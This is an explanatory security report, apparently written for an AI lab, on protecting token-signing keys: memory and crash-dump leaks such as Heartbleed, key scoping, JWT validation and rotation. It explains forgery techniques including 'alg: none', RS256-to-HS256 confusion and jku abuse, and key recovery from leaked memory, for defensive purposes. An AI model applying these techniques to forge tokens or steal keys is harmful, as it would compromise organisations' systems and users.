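Heartbleed, a flaw made public in April 2014, let attackers read a server's memory without waiting for a crash. It was in OpenSSL, a library that many websites used for encrypted connections. A visitor's computer could send the server a short "heartbeat" message and get it back. The message included a figure for its length, which OpenSSL didn't check. An attacker could send almost nothing, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive whatever lay next to the message in memory.

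In *Answering the Critical Question* (2014), Cloudflare, which handles web traffic for other companies, said it might be impossible to steal private keys this way. Its servers loaded the key at startup, at a low memory address, and the flaw exposed only memory above the attacker's message. Cloudflare also reported that its engineers had searched gigabytes of leaked memory without finding a key. On 11 April, the company put a vulnerable server online and invited anyone to steal its private key.

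Fedor Indutny, a software engineer, obtained the key about nine hours later, after sending at least 2.5 million requests. Ilkka Mattila of Finland's National Cyber Security Centre submitted it 50 minutes after Indutny and needed only about 100,000 requests. Sullivan records in *The Results of the CloudFlare Challenge* that two more people had the key by the next morning. Sullivan suspected that rebooting the server might have helped the attackers.

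Cloudflare then tracked the two primes through OpenSSL's memory and published a better explanation in *Searching for The Prime Suspect*. At startup there was one copy of each prime. The first request left behind fragments from calculations and a second, lasting copy of each prime, which OpenSSL kept to speed up its arithmetic. As traffic grew, OpenSSL scattered temporary copies throughout its memory, partly because it released a number's old block without erasing it when the number needed more space. Cloudflare's engineers had been right about where the original key was but hadn't known about the copies.

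### Keys taken from running programs since then

CircleCI builds and tests software for other companies. On 16 December 2022, malware infected an engineer's laptop and stole a session the engineer had opened with two-factor authentication. The engineer's job included creating access tokens for production systems, which let the intruder copy customers' tokens, keys and settings on 22 December. That data was encrypted, but the intruder had also taken the encryption keys from a running process, according to CircleCI's incident report.

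CircleCI began investigating on 29 December, after a customer reported suspicious activity, and on 4 January it advised all customers to replace every secret they had stored with it. By the time it published its report, fewer than five customers had told it of break-ins to their other systems. The company didn't explain how the intruder read the process's memory. These keys encrypted data and didn't sign tokens, but an intruder who can read a process's memory can take either kind.

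A case from February 2026 is closer to token forgery. MUNGE is a program that vouches for users' identities on computing clusters. *CVE-2026-25506*, by MUNGE's maintainer (Dunlap, 2026), describes how anyone with access to a machine running MUNGE could send it a malformed message and extract its secret key from memory. With the key, they could impersonate any user to services that relied on MUNGE. A security audit found the flaw, and Dunlap knew of no attacks.

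OSG (2026), a US research-computing consortium, warned that on clusters using MUNGE with Slurm, a job scheduler, an attacker could impersonate even root, the account with full control of a machine. It advised sites to replace their keys after fixing the software. Replacing the keys meant stopping MUNGE across the whole cluster and disrupting running jobs. EGI, OSG's European counterpart, rated the risk as critical in *CRITICAL Risk MUNGE buffer overflow vulnerability* (2026). A lab that trains models on a Slurm cluster with MUNGE should add the MUNGE key to its inventory.

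### Keeping the key out of the dump

In 2014, Cloudflare was testing moving keys into a separate process to protect them from flaws like Heartbleed. Larkfield could do the same with its package repository. The web-facing program would handle user requests and ask a small signing program for each signature. A flaw in the web-facing program would then expose only that program's memory, and its crash dumps wouldn't contain the key. The signing program needs its own user account, or an intruder in the web-facing program may be able to read the signing program's memory. Separate accounts wouldn't stop an intruder with administrator access to the server.

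The signing program can crash too, so its memory also needs protection. Scrash, a research tool described in *Knowledge & Learning-based Adaptable System for Sensitive Information Identification and Handling* (2021), lets programmers put secrets in a special area of memory that it wipes before writing the crash dump. Engineers can still use the rest of the dump to find the fault. Linux also lets a program exclude chosen memory from dumps. Both methods protect only the memory the programmer has chosen, so they would have missed the copies that OpenSSL left elsewhere.

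Turning off dumps on signing servers is simpler. That makes crashes harder to diagnose, but a small program shouldn't crash often, and the server can still log the names of the functions that were running. If Larkfield can't do without dumps, the server can encrypt each one as it is written, using a public key whose private half is kept on another machine and takes two people to use. That way, someone who breaks into the server later can't read the old dumps.

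Larkfield should give swap space and snapshots the same protection, and switch off any diagnostic page that produces a dump on request. Attackers exploited such a page at TeleMessage, a message-archiving service, where anyone could download a copy of the program's memory without logging in, according to the network security vendor Aviatrix.

### Stopping the transfer

In September 2023, Microsoft said it had fixed the race condition that it blamed for letting the key into a crash dump, an explanation it later withdrew. It said it had also improved how it prevented, detected and responded to keys in crash dumps, and how it scanned its debugging environment for them.

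According to Microsoft's March 2024 correction, the company's standard debugging process now forbids taking such dumps out of production. This change is more useful because it protects the key even if nobody realises the key is in the dump. But people can break the rule, especially during an outage, so the network should also have no route from signing servers to the debugging environment. Engineers can examine dumps on an isolated machine inside production and send out only a text report.

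A lab should also block its signing servers from sending automatic crash reports to outside companies, because the reports can contain the servers' memory. *Decrypting VPN traffic via crashdumps* (2024) repeats an unproven story from Syria in about 2011, in which somebody crashed people's VPN software so that Windows would send its memory to Microsoft unencrypted and an eavesdropper could intercept it.

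Dumps that reach a crash server should stay there for days rather than years. *Crashing Privacy* (Satvat, 2018) examined about 2.5 million crash reports that a browser maker had collected over six years and published after removing some personal details. The reports still contained 21,298 session and token identifiers and at least 621 passwords. The published data didn't include memory images, so these secrets came from web addresses and users' comments. The study therefore shows how secrets accumulate in old crash reports, but not how often memory dumps contain keys.

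Larkfield might delete dumps after 14 days but keep the record of who opened them for much longer. If it finds that a dump contained a working key, it should replace the key even if it has deleted the dump, since someone may have made a copy.

### Why scans miss keys

A company can scan each dump for secrets before letting it leave production. Simple scanners look for text patterns, such as the line that marks the start of a private key file. A running program usually turns that text into numbers, which may look nothing like the file. Here are eight invented bytes of a key in three forms:

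```
text in a key file                W8IZfqBE0w8=
bytes in memory                   5b c2 19 7e a0 44 d3 0f
same number, lowest byte first    0f d3 44 a0 7e 19 c2 5b
```

A search for any one of these won't find the other two. In *Cracking Cloudflare's heartbleed challenge*, Indutny explains that he avoided this problem by looking for a 128-byte number that divided *n* and calculating the rest of the private key from it. He didn't look for a key file, partly because the server loaded it only at startup.

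A company can scan its own dumps using the same method. The scanner needs only public keys, so it doesn't become another place to steal private keys from. It should unpack compressed files first, then test both byte orders.

The method still misses fragments of a prime, which can be enough to recover an RSA key with a mathematical technique called Coppersmith's attack. For a 2,048-bit key, the attack needs only 64 consecutive bytes from the right end of a prime, but the scanner would miss them because they don't divide *n*. It would also miss keys that a program has converted to another form to speed up calculation, as wolfSSL had done with the data Agarwal recovered.

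A scan for keys is worth running as a last check, but a clean result shouldn't be the reason for letting a dump leave production. Cloudflare's staff scanned leaked memory extensively and found no trace of a key they had put on the server themselves, according to the company's *The Heartbleed Aftermath*. Microsoft also reported in March 2024 that it had found limitations in its credential scanning.

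### A planted-key test

An auditor can test all these controls together by planting a dummy key and seeing where it ends up. Researchers already use parts of this method. 3mdeb's *ram-wipe* (2025) tested software that erases a computer's memory at shutdown. The developers recorded the disk encryption key beforehand so that they could look for it in a memory dump afterwards. The Black Hat researchers crashed their SSH server to see which keys survived.

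At Larkfield, the auditor creates a dummy key pair that no relying party trusts and records every number in the private key. A second instance of the signing program, on a server set up exactly like the real one, loads the dummy key and signs several thousand test tokens, because some copies of the key appear in memory only after the program has done some work. The auditor then crashes the program while it is signing, and later crashes the whole server, which may also save the operating system's memory.

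The auditor waits a week to allow for uploads and backups, then searches the crash folder, the swap space, the central crash server, the symbol service, support tickets, chat, backups and the laptops of engineers who investigate crashes. The search should include the key's text form, its raw bytes in both orders, and short pieces of each prime. A match of sixteen consecutive bytes is almost certainly not a coincidence. The auditor can search for arbitrary pieces because they have the private key, which an ordinary scanner lacks. They can safely load it into every search tool because the key is worthless.

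If the search for the dummy key finds nothing, the controls may have worked, the server may never have produced a dump, or the search may have been faulty. The auditor should check the server's records to see whether the crash produced a dump, and test the search by putting a copy of the dummy key in one file in each store. If the search misses the file in a store, the result for that store doesn't count.

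Suppose the first test at Larkfield finds the key in the crash folder, as the tools team expected, but also on the central crash server and in that server's backup. A software update had turned automatic uploads back on. The team blocks these uploads at the network and repeats the test after each major update.

The test should also include people. The auditor can open a support ticket about the crash, pose as the software maker to request the dump, and see whether an engineer attaches it.

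### What stays in memory after a move to hardware

An HSM that never releases the signing key keeps it out of the server's crash dumps. A confidential virtual machine doesn't give this protection if it loads the key into its own memory, because crash software running inside it can read that memory decrypted and write it to an unencrypted dump.

Even with an HSM, the server's memory contains the password or other credential it uses to request signatures. A thief who finds this credential in a dump may be able to get tokens signed. Larkfield should set the HSM to accept the credential only from the signing server, and should replace the credential if a dump goes missing. The planted-key test still works with a dummy credential in place of the dummy key.

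Memory also contains tokens that the identity provider has just issued. If they expire after an hour and nobody can open a dump until the next day, the tokens in it are useless, so a mandatory delay is an easy precaution. The delay doesn't help with sessions that last for days, or with a flaw that lets an attacker read live memory.

Citrix announced such a flaw on 23 March 2026 in NetScaler, an appliance that many companies use for remote access. It affected only appliances set up as SAML identity providers, and attackers could read their memory without logging in, according to Infosecurity Magazine. watchTowr Labs' *Please, We Beg, Just One Weekend Free Of Appliances* later reported that the announcement covered at least two separate flaws of this kind. Attackers were exploiting the announced flaw by 30 March, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-3055* (2026).

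The law firm Mishcon de Reya warned in *CitrixBleed Redux* (2026) that attackers could use the Citrix flaw to take over users' sessions. This did not require the signing key, so an HSM would not have protected those users. Companies that installed the fix also needed to end every open session, because a session stolen before the update could still work after it.

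## Limiting where each key is valid and checking the issuer

Larkfield can't rule out that someone will steal a signing key, so it should also limit what a thief could do with one. The reach of a key is the set of users, systems and environments for which relying parties accept a token signed with it. A lab can shrink that reach by using more keys, each for a smaller part of its systems. But anyone holding a signing key can sign any token with it, so these limits hold only if relying parties refuse tokens signed with the wrong key.

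### Dividing keys by tenant, audience and environment

A hosted identity provider can give each tenant its own key, so a thief who copies Larkfield's key can't pose as anyone at the provider's other customers. It can also use a separate key for each audience, meaning each application. Someone who stole payroll's key could pose as any payroll user, including an administrator, but only to payroll. Using a different key for each environment separates production from the development and staging copies engineers use for testing.

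Suppose Larkfield's staff can log in to 40 applications, each with a copy in all three environments. That makes 120 relying parties.

| How Larkfield divides its keys | Keys | What one copied key reaches | Rotations a year, at one every three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key for everything | 1 | All 120 copies | 4 |
| One per environment | 3 | 40 applications in one environment | 12 |
| One per application | 40 | One application in all three environments | 160 |
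| One per application in each environment | 120 | One application in one environment | 480 |

If Larkfield uses a single key, someone who steals it from a development server can get into production payroll and the cloud account that holds the weights. Adding two keys, so that each environment has its own, prevents this. One key per application would limit each key to three copies of that application, but a key stolen from a development server would still work in production. Development servers are usually the least protected, so Larkfield should separate the environments first.

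After that, Larkfield could split production in two. If three of the 40 applications give access to the weights, those three would share one key and the other 37 would share another. Larkfield would then have four keys and 16 rotations a year. Someone who stole the key for the 37 couldn't use it to forge a login to the weight store.

The table understates the reach of some keys. A key that works only for the cloud account still gives access to everything the account's roles can open. The table also covers only the case where a thief copies one key. If one signing service can use all 120 keys, an intruder who controls it gains as much as if there were only one key for everything. Larkfield therefore needs a separate signing service for each environment, each with its own credentials.

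### What the extra keys cost

Adding keys leaves the load on the hardware security modules (HSMs) about the same, because people log in just as often and so need no more signatures. But if Larkfield keeps the keys apart by giving each environment its own pair of modules, it needs six modules instead of two. It could save money by keeping the development key in software, but only if it has confirmed that production systems reject tokens signed with that key.

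Storage can be a bigger problem for a hosted provider. Suppose it keeps a current key and a spare for each of 100,000 customers, and one module holds 10,000 keys. It needs 20 modules at each site to store the keys, even if three could handle all the signing. It could instead store the keys outside the modules, encrypted with a master key, and load each one when a customer logs in. That slows signing and requires every signing key to be exportable in encrypted form, which HSM owners normally avoid.

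Administrative work also grows. At 480 rotations a year, Larkfield would replace more than one key a day, which nobody should attempt by hand. Each application also has to fetch the right key set, and a mistake either locks people out or, less noticeably, makes a key valid in more places than intended.

In an emergency, though, separate keys save work. If Larkfield suspects that someone has stolen the payroll key, it can withdraw that key and lock people out of only payroll. With one key for everything, it would have to stop all logins on suspicion alone, and whoever decides will be tempted to wait for proof.

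### How far NIST wants providers to go

Galluzzo and Regenscheid require keys to be "scoped at the lowest reasonable level", such as a single tenant, a customer or a set of customers. A key made for one segment must not work outside it. In their example, a cloud provider protects its commercial signing keys less strictly than its government ones, and someone who steals a commercial key shouldn't be able to use it to enter a government tenant. They also want providers and federal customers to document each key's scope, and to cover it in a trust agreement if separate organisations accept each other's logins.

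The word "reasonable" leaves a provider a lot of room, because a set of customers could be ten small agencies or every company on the service. NIST evidently expected practical difficulties with scoping keys, since it asked reviewers of the December 2025 draft about them. NIST (2026) published the final guidelines on 15 September, and contracts should cite that version. A customer should also define the segment in the contract, because a vendor could share a key among thousands of companies and still claim to meet the draft's wording.

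### Amazon's derived keys

Amazon Web Services (AWS) builds the limits into the key itself. Customers sign each request to AWS, usually with a method called Signature Version 4. In this method, the customer's program uses its long-term secret access key to derive a signing key that works for only one service, in one region, on one day.

The derivation uses a keyed hash (HMAC), which combines a key and a message into a fixed-length result, here 32 bytes. Anyone with the same key and message gets the same result, but nobody can feasibly work back from the result to the key. AWS chains four of these. For a request to its storage service, S3, in the us-east-1 region on 7 October 2026, the chain is:

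```
date key     = HMAC("AWS4" + secret access key, "20261007")
region key   = HMAC(date key,    "us-east-1")
service key  = HMAC(region key,  "s3")
signing key  = HMAC(service key, "aws4_request")

signature    = HMAC(signing key, string to sign)
```

The string to sign contains the algorithm, the time, a hash of the request, and again the date, region and service. AWS repeats the calculation and compares the signatures.

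Suppose a thief finds this signing key in a crash dump. For the rest of the day, they can sign storage requests in us-east-1 as the customer. If they send one to Frankfurt, AWS uses "eu-central-1" in the second step and gets a different signing key, so the signatures don't match. To make the right key for Frankfurt, the thief needs the date key, which comes three steps earlier and can't be recovered from the signing key because each step is one-way. To make tomorrow's keys, they need the secret access key.

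Keys earlier in the chain are valid more widely. The date key works for every service in every region that day, and the region key works for every service in one region. A program that only reads from storage should therefore receive only the last key.

AWS normally also rejects a request that arrives more than five minutes after its timestamp. This limits how long a captured request can be reused, but someone with the signing key can still sign new ones.

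This design's big advantage is that developers can't forget to check the region, because a signature for the wrong region fails. The method doesn't limit the secret access key, so a thief who steals it can derive a key for any day, region and service. AWS offers temporary credentials as an alternative to long-term ones. Checking a signature also requires the same secret as making one, so anyone who steals the checking system's keys can forge requests.

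A newer version, SigV4a, is for requests that might go to more than one region. It uses a key pair, and AWS stores only the public key. But the customer signs every request with the same private key, regardless of date, region or service, and lists the permitted regions in a signed header. Anyone who steals the private key can list any region. AWS's tools switch to SigV4a automatically for storage addresses that span several regions, so a lab that relies on SigV4's narrower keys should check which version its programs use.

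An identity provider that shares a secret with each relying party could copy the older method. It would compute HMAC(master secret, "payroll/production") and give payroll only the result. Payroll could then check or forge tokens meant for it, but couldn't forge tokens for the expenses system.

### Checking a token in the right order

Ordinary token-signing keys have no built-in limits on where they are valid, so a forger who has one can name any issuer and audience. If the production copy of payroll also accepts Larkfield's development key, anyone who steals that key can forge tokens for production, even though Larkfield keeps separate keys. Microsoft had a similar problem in 2023, when its mail system accepted a consumer key.

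The standard advice on checking JSON Web Tokens is RFC 8725, from February 2020. Sheffer, Hardt and Jones (2026), in *JSON Web Token Best Current Practices*, have drafted a replacement for their own earlier document, adding attacks that people have found since. The version of 21 August 2026 is still a draft. Together with Microsoft's developer documentation, it supports a procedure like this:

| Step | What the relying party does | What an attacker gains if it doesn't |
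|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the issuer | Takes the expected issuer from its own settings | Can log people in from an identity provider of their own |
| 2. Get the keys | Uses only keys from that issuer's key set | Can sign with their own key and supply the public half |
| 3. Fix the algorithm | Allows only the algorithm assigned to the key | May be able to forge tokens without a private key |
| 4. Check the signature | Rejects the token if any part of the check fails | Can write any token |
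| 5. Check the issuer | Compares the token's issuer with the expected one and with the key's owner | Can use one issuer's stolen key to impersonate another issuer's users |
| 6. Check the tenant | Accepts only the organisations on its list | Can get in with a genuine token from their own organisation |
| 7. Check the audience | Rejects a token that doesn't name it | Can use a token meant for another application |
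| 8. Check the times | Rejects a token that has expired or isn't yet valid | Can use a stolen token until the key is withdrawn |

The order matters because an attacker could have written everything in the token until the signature is verified. A relying party that accepts several issuers can read the issuer field before verifying the signature, but only to select an issuer from its own list.

The token's header can contain an address for fetching keys, in the "jku" field. If payroll fetches keys from that address, the attacker can host their own public key there, and the signature will pass. The attacker can also put in an address on Larkfield's internal network to make payroll send a request that an outsider couldn't. Sheffer and colleagues suggest a list of permitted addresses. Larkfield's applications have only a few issuers, so they can ignore the field. The attacker also controls the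 key identifier ("kid"), and an application that pastes it into a database query may run the attacker's commands.

### Forging a token without the private key

Two of the best-known attacks work because the relying party uses whatever algorithm the token specifies. In the simpler one, the attacker changes "alg" to "none" and removes the signature, and some libraries accepted the result as valid. Some developers then blocked "none", but attackers bypassed the check with "noNE". A list of permitted algorithms avoids this problem because it rejects any value not on the list, however it is spelled.

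The other attack uses the identity provider's public key. Suppose the provider signs with RS256, an RSA algorithm. The attacker downloads the RSA public key from the published key set and changes "alg" in a forged token to HS256, which uses a shared secret. They compute a keyed hash of the token, with the public key as the secret. A vulnerable library reads "HS256", looks up the key it has for this issuer and repeats the calculation. The results match, so the library accepts a token forged using only public information. Sheffer and colleagues now require each key to have exactly one algorithm, and want libraries to enforce this every time a key is used.

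Even if a library checks a token's signature, an application that parses the token itself can read different claims from the ones the library verified. Signed objects can come in a second format, and an attacker can craft one that causes this mismatch. The application should use only the claims that the library returns after the check. Some libraries have also treated successful decryption as proof that a token is genuine. If the relying party publishes an encryption key, anyone can use it to encrypt a token, so decryption doesn't show who wrote the token.

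### Getting in with a genuine token

The tenant and audience checks matter even if nobody has stolen a key. Many applications accept logins from any organisation that uses Entra. An attacker can set up an organisation in Entra, create a user and get a token with a valid signature. An application that serves only certain customers therefore has to check the token's tenant against its list of allowed tenants.

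The application should also look up accounts by tenant and subject together. Microsoft points out that two tokens with the same subject but different tenants describe different users. An application that searches by subject alone could show one company's data to someone at another.

Suppose Ana logs in to a survey tool that a contractor runs, and the contractor sends her token to payroll. The signature, issuer, tenant and times are all valid, and only the audience shows that the token wasn't meant for payroll. Sheffer and colleagues require an audience whenever an issuer serves more than one relying party, or might in future, and say the relying party must reject a token without one.

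The audience check works best when each application has its own signing key. The check alone won't stop someone who has the signing key, because they can write "payroll" in the audience field. If payroll has its own key, an attacker with the survey tool's key can't forge a token that payroll will accept.

The time check should limit a token's total lifetime as well as confirm that the token has not expired. Otherwise, someone who used a signing key for one minute could create a token that lasts ten years. If Larkfield's tokens last an hour, its applications should refuse any with a longer lifetime.

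An identity provider may sign other kinds of token with the same key, such as access tokens, logout notices and security alerts, and an attacker may be able to pass off one kind as another. The "typ" field can prevent this, but Ana's token has the value "JWT", which any kind of token can use. Sheffer and colleagues recommend a specific value for each new kind of token. For older systems, which might reject tokens with an unfamiliar type, they also suggest a separate key for each kind.

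### Key sets that several issuers share

The second step is simple if each issuer publishes its own key set. In Entra, each organisation's tenant is a separate issuer, and the tenant's ID is part of the issuer's name. Microsoft also publishes shared key sets, because an application that accepts logins from thousands of organisations would otherwise have to fetch thousands of key sets.

To keep the keys apart, Microsoft adds an issuer to every entry in the shared list. Here is its sample list in simplified form, with invented names:

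```
key A   may sign for   login.example/{tenantid}
key B   may sign for   login.example/{tenantid}
key C   may sign for   login.example/personal
```

Keys A and B can sign for any organisation, so the issuer in their entries contains a placeholder for the tenant ID. Key C can sign only for personal accounts. When an application receives a token, it finds the key's entry by the key identifier and reads the issuer listed there. It replaces any placeholder with the tenant ID from the token, and the result must match the token's issuer exactly. The application then checks that it accepts this issuer and that the tenant ID in the issuer matches the token's separate tenant field.

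Suppose a thief with key C forges a token for a Larkfield researcher, with "login.example/larkfield" as the issuer. The signature is valid and the key is on the list, but the list restricts key C to the issuer "login.example/personal", so the application rejects the token. An application that checked only the signature and the issuer field would accept it.

A thief with key A would succeed, because the application would put Larkfield's tenant ID into the placeholder and everything would match. Microsoft's check therefore separates personal accounts from work accounts, but it doesn't separate organisations that share a key. Separating them requires a key for each organisation, with that organisation's name in the key's entry.

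The issuer check is also easy to get wrong. Microsoft's pseudocode for it rejects every token if copied directly into C#. The last line compares the tenant ID with part of the issuer URL, and C# leaves a slash on the end of that part. This fails safely, but a developer in a hurry to get logins working might delete the line.

Larkfield can avoid most of this for applications that serve only its own staff. They can fetch Microsoft's keys from an address specific to Larkfield's tenant, and then only have to check that the token's issuer matches the single issuer published there. An application with its own signing key has to add its application ID to the address to get the right keys. An application that saves a copy of a shared list should save each key's issuer with the key.

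A lab can create the same problem without using Microsoft's systems. Suppose Larkfield's platform team publishes the public keys of its main and evaluation clusters in one file because that is easier to maintain. The cloud account fetches the file to check the main cluster's tokens and accepts any key in it. Anyone with the evaluation cluster's signing key can then forge a training program's token, so that key belongs on the list of keys that can be used to reach the weights. The remedy is to publish each cluster's keys in a separate file at its own address and give each cluster its own issuer name.

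### One validation library for every application

Because these checks are easy to get wrong, most developers shouldn't write them themselves. For applications built with ASP.NET, its web framework, Microsoft recommends its own library, which it says handles validation. If an organisation's applications all share one library, as the Cyber Safety Review Board recommended, its developers can review that code carefully and write the fix for a newly discovered attack once, though each application still has to install the update.

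A flaw in the library affects every application that uses it at once. The missing issuer check in Microsoft's library contributed to the 2023 intrusion, and library faults also allowed the attacks with "none" and HS256.

Suppose Larkfield's 40 applications each have their own validation code, with a 5 per cent chance of a serious mistake in each. On average, two will be open to forgery, and there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one will be. If they instead share a well-reviewed library with a 1 per cent chance of a serious mistake, all 40 are probably safe, but there is a 1 per cent chance that all are open to forgery. For most applications, that risk is worth accepting. For the weight store, Larkfield could add a gateway that checks each token again with different code, so that a forger would need a flaw in both.

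A company that adopts a single library for token validation should publish how many of its applications use it. In the November 2025 announcement of its security progress report, Microsoft said that 99.6 per cent of its employees and devices used phishing-resistant login and that it had found and fixed 99.5 per cent of live secrets in its code. The announcement has no figure for token validation.

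Even if a common library checks most tokens, many applications may not use it. Suppose a company has 1,000 applications, and the ten busiest receive 95 per cent of all tokens. If the company moves only those ten to the library, it can truthfully report that the library checks 95 per cent of tokens, while 990 applications still use something else. A forger can choose which application to attack and will prefer one of the 990. A customer should therefore ask how many applications are still outside the library and whether any of them can read sensitive data.

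An application that uses the library may still have some checks switched off, because developers sometimes disable them to get a test working and forget to switch them back on. Larkfield can detect this by sending each application tokens it should refuse. These should include an expired token, one for another application, one from an unknown tenant, one with no audience and one with "none" as the algorithm.

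The same test can show whether the four keys are separate. For each of the 120 relying parties, Larkfield creates a token for a made-up user with the fields that party expects, signs a copy with each key, and presents all four. Exactly 120 of the 480 combinations should work. If even one production application accepts a token signed with the development key, the lab should treat that key as a production key until it fixes the application.

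## Rotating keys without locking users out

If Larkfield divides its staff logins among four signing keys and replaces each one every three months, it will change a key 16 times a year. Each change can lock people out in two ways. If the identity provider starts signing with a key that relying parties haven't fetched yet, they will reject the new tokens. If the provider withdraws the old public key too early, they will reject tokens that haven't expired. Duende Software's *Signing Key Management And Rotation In IdentityServer*, the documentation for an identity provider product, recommends a gradual change that avoids both problems.

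### A planned rotation, hour by hour

Suppose relying parties cache the key set for up to 24 hours, tokens last an hour, and any two clocks may differ by up to five minutes. The first two figures are common defaults. Microsoft's .NET platform caches keys for 24 hours, and Duende's product issues one-hour tokens.

| Time | What the identity provider does | Why it can do so then |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | Publishes the new public key next to the old one, but keeps signing with the old key | Relying parties need time to fetch the new key |
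| Tuesday 09:05 | Starts signing with the new key | Every copy of the key set from before the change has expired |
| Tuesday 10:10 | Withdraws the old public key | Every token signed with the old key has expired |
| Straight afterwards | Destroys every copy of the old private key | Nothing needs it any more |

A relying party that fetched the key set just before 09:00 on Monday may use that copy until 09:00 on Tuesday, or until 09:05 if its clock is five minutes slow. The last token signed with the old key, at 09:05 on Tuesday, expires at 10:05, but a relying party whose clock is five minutes slow will accept it until 10:10.

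The identity provider could destroy the old private key as soon as it starts using the new one, because checking the remaining tokens requires only the old public key. Keeping the private key for another hour lets the provider switch back if something goes wrong. Galluzzo and Regenscheid want providers to log the destruction and automate it where possible. Backups make destroying the key difficult, since nobody can easily delete one file from a year of archives. Larkfield could encrypt the backup of each signing key with a separate key, then destroy that separate key when the signing key retires.

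Providers usually allow much more than a day for relying parties to fetch the new key. Okta normally generates it a few weeks before use, and Duende's product publishes it 14 days before use by default. Okta also tells relying parties how long to cache the key set, and shortens that time as a change approaches so that they check again soon. The long wait is sensible, but relying parties will accept tokens signed with the new key as soon as they fetch it, so the key needs full protection before it signs anything.

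SecureAuth's *Troubleshooting* describes what happens without the wait. SecureAuth makes a login check that companies can add to Microsoft's Entra. When a company changed the check's certificate, Entra kept using its saved copy of the old key set and rejected the logins.

An organisation can also skip the wait by clearing every relying party's saved keys when it switches keys. Duende Software recommends this only if the organisation controls all the applications, can restart them together, and doesn't mind making everyone log in again.

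### Withdrawing a stolen key

Suppose Larkfield learns at 09:00 on Monday that someone has stolen the key. It immediately withdraws the public half and starts signing with a new key. Payroll fetched the key set at 08:59, so it may accept forged tokens until 08:59 on Tuesday.

A forger's access can last longer than that. If the cloud token service also saves keys for 24 hours, a forger posing as a researcher and an approver could get the role that reads weights at 08:58 on Tuesday. That role lasts eight hours, so the forger could still be downloading weights almost 32 hours after Larkfield withdrew the key. Sessions in other applications might last for days.

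Many relying parties fetch the key set again when a token arrives with a key identifier they don't recognise. Microsoft recommends this, but no more than once every five minutes. It lets genuine users log in soon after an emergency key change, because the first token signed with the new key triggers a fetch. It doesn't help withdraw the old key, because a token forged with that key carries an identifier that is still in the relying party's saved copy and so doesn't trigger a fetch.

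Microsoft also recommends refreshing the saved keys every hour, so that applications respond quickly when a key disappears from the list. But its sample procedure only adds new keys and extends the life of those still listed, so an application that follows it will accept a withdrawn key until 24 hours after the last refresh that included it. An application can drop withdrawn keys sooner by replacing its whole saved set each time it successfully fetches a new one.

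In an emergency, Larkfield should restart its applications, which usually clears the saved keys, rather than wait for the keys to expire. The lab should have a list of who can restart each of its 40 applications. It should restart the three that give access to the weights first, and then end any session that a forger might have opened. The gateway in front of the weight store could also check every token against a list of banned keys. This list should include each key itself as well as its identifier, because some libraries try every saved key if a token has no identifier.

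A hosted provider may not let the customer do all this. Auth0 advises customers to wait at least 24 hours before revoking the previous key in a planned change, and has a separate button that replaces and revokes a key at once. Okta's customers can't manually rotate the keys of its built-in token issuer, so in an emergency they depend on Okta to rotate them.

### How long to use each key

The table compares NIST's draft limits with providers' defaults. The defaults are much longer for SAML certificates than for keys that sign JSON Web Tokens. The SAML defaults come from Microsoft, Google's *Maintain SAML certificates* and Teleport's *Rotating SAML Signing Certificates*, which is written for customers of an access-control product.

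| Key | Usage period | Mean remaining life if stolen |
|---|---|---|
| NIST draft: hosted, shared among customers | 30 days at most | 15 days |
| NIST draft: hosted, one customer | 3 months at most | 6 to 7 weeks |
| NIST draft: on the organisation's own premises | 1 year at most | 6 months |
| Okta, token signing | About 3 months | 6 to 7 weeks |
| Entra, token signing | No fixed period | Unknown |
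| Entra, SAML certificate | 3 years | 18 months |
| Google Workspace, SAML certificate | 5 years | 2½ years |
| Okta, SAML certificate | 10 years | 5 years |

The last column assumes that the theft is equally likely at any moment in the usage period, *P*. A key stolen at time *t* has *P* − *t* left, and the average over all possible times is half the period:

```
mean remaining life = (1/P) × ∫ from 0 to P of (P − t) dt = P/2
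```

Relying parties continue to accept a key after its owner stops signing with it. By default, Duende's product retires a key after 90 days but publishes the public half for another 14. A key stolen at a random moment before retirement therefore works for 59 days on average, plus any time that relying parties keep using saved copies of the public key. For tokens that last one hour, publishing the key for 14 days after retirement is far longer than necessary.

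Scheduled rotation protects best against a thief who is slow to use the key. If a thief needs ten days to work out what a stolen key opens, the key will retire first only if it had less than ten days left when it was stolen. The chance of that is one in three with a 30-day rotation period, 11 per cent with 90 days and under 3 per cent with a year. A thief who needs only an afternoon will nearly always succeed. A short period limits how long an undetected theft stays useful, but it isn't a substitute for withdrawing a key as soon as someone suspects a theft.

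Default lifetimes for SAML certificates far exceed NIST's draft limits. Entra's three years is 12 times the maximum for a hosted key that serves one customer, and Okta's ten years is 40 times. Auth0 doesn't even enforce the expiry date for customers who log in to its administration dashboard through their own SAML identity provider, so an expired certificate keeps working until someone asks for a change.

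According to *Important Information About Signing Key Rollover in Azure AD*, an old Microsoft notice to developers, Microsoft used to replace Entra's token-signing keys every six weeks, slightly longer than the 30 days in NIST's draft, and all tenants shared a key. Microsoft now promises no interval, which at least keeps developers from building applications that work only if the keys change on a known date. NIST asked reviewers whether the draft's periods were the right length, so a lab should check for newer figures before writing any into a contract.

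### Certificates that somebody has to change by hand

SAML certificates last so long partly because many applications can't fetch new ones, so an administrator has to install them. For example, AppsAnywhere's *Replacing Entra SAML SSO signing certificate* tells administrators of a software delivery product to save the new certificate in the product first, then activate it in Entra. Logins fail between the two steps because the product no longer trusts the certificate that Entra is still using. The outage might last two minutes, or an afternoon if different teams run the two systems.

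Google lets a customer keep two valid certificates and move applications to the new one a few at a time. This avoids the risk of switching every application at once, but the customer must still update the settings for each application both in Google and in the application itself.

Duende's product signs SAML messages and JSON Web Tokens with the same key, which gives an organisation one schedule to manage. But if a SAML application needs its certificate installed by hand, someone must update it at every rotation, and the organisation may be tempted to rotate the shared key less often. Larkfield should give such applications a separate key, so that they can't delay replacement of the key that signs tokens for the weight store.

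An inventory should therefore record which applications can switch to a new key automatically. According to Microsoft's 2024 instructions, an administrator can test this by telling Entra to sign one application's tokens with a particular key, logging in to the application from a new browser session, and repeating this for each available key. If a login fails, the application probably has a key written into its code or settings. Larkfield can test one application at a time this way and find the problem before an emergency.

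AD FS, from which the SolarWinds attackers stole keys, has the same difficulty. Dirteam's *Making the case for 30 day token signing and token decrypting certificates* (2021) explains that its author used to recommend longer-lived certificates because administrators mostly set up each connection to a relying party by hand, so every change meant a lot of work. It argues for 30 days because AD FS can now configure connections from published metadata and the SolarWinds attacks showed the danger of a stolen key.

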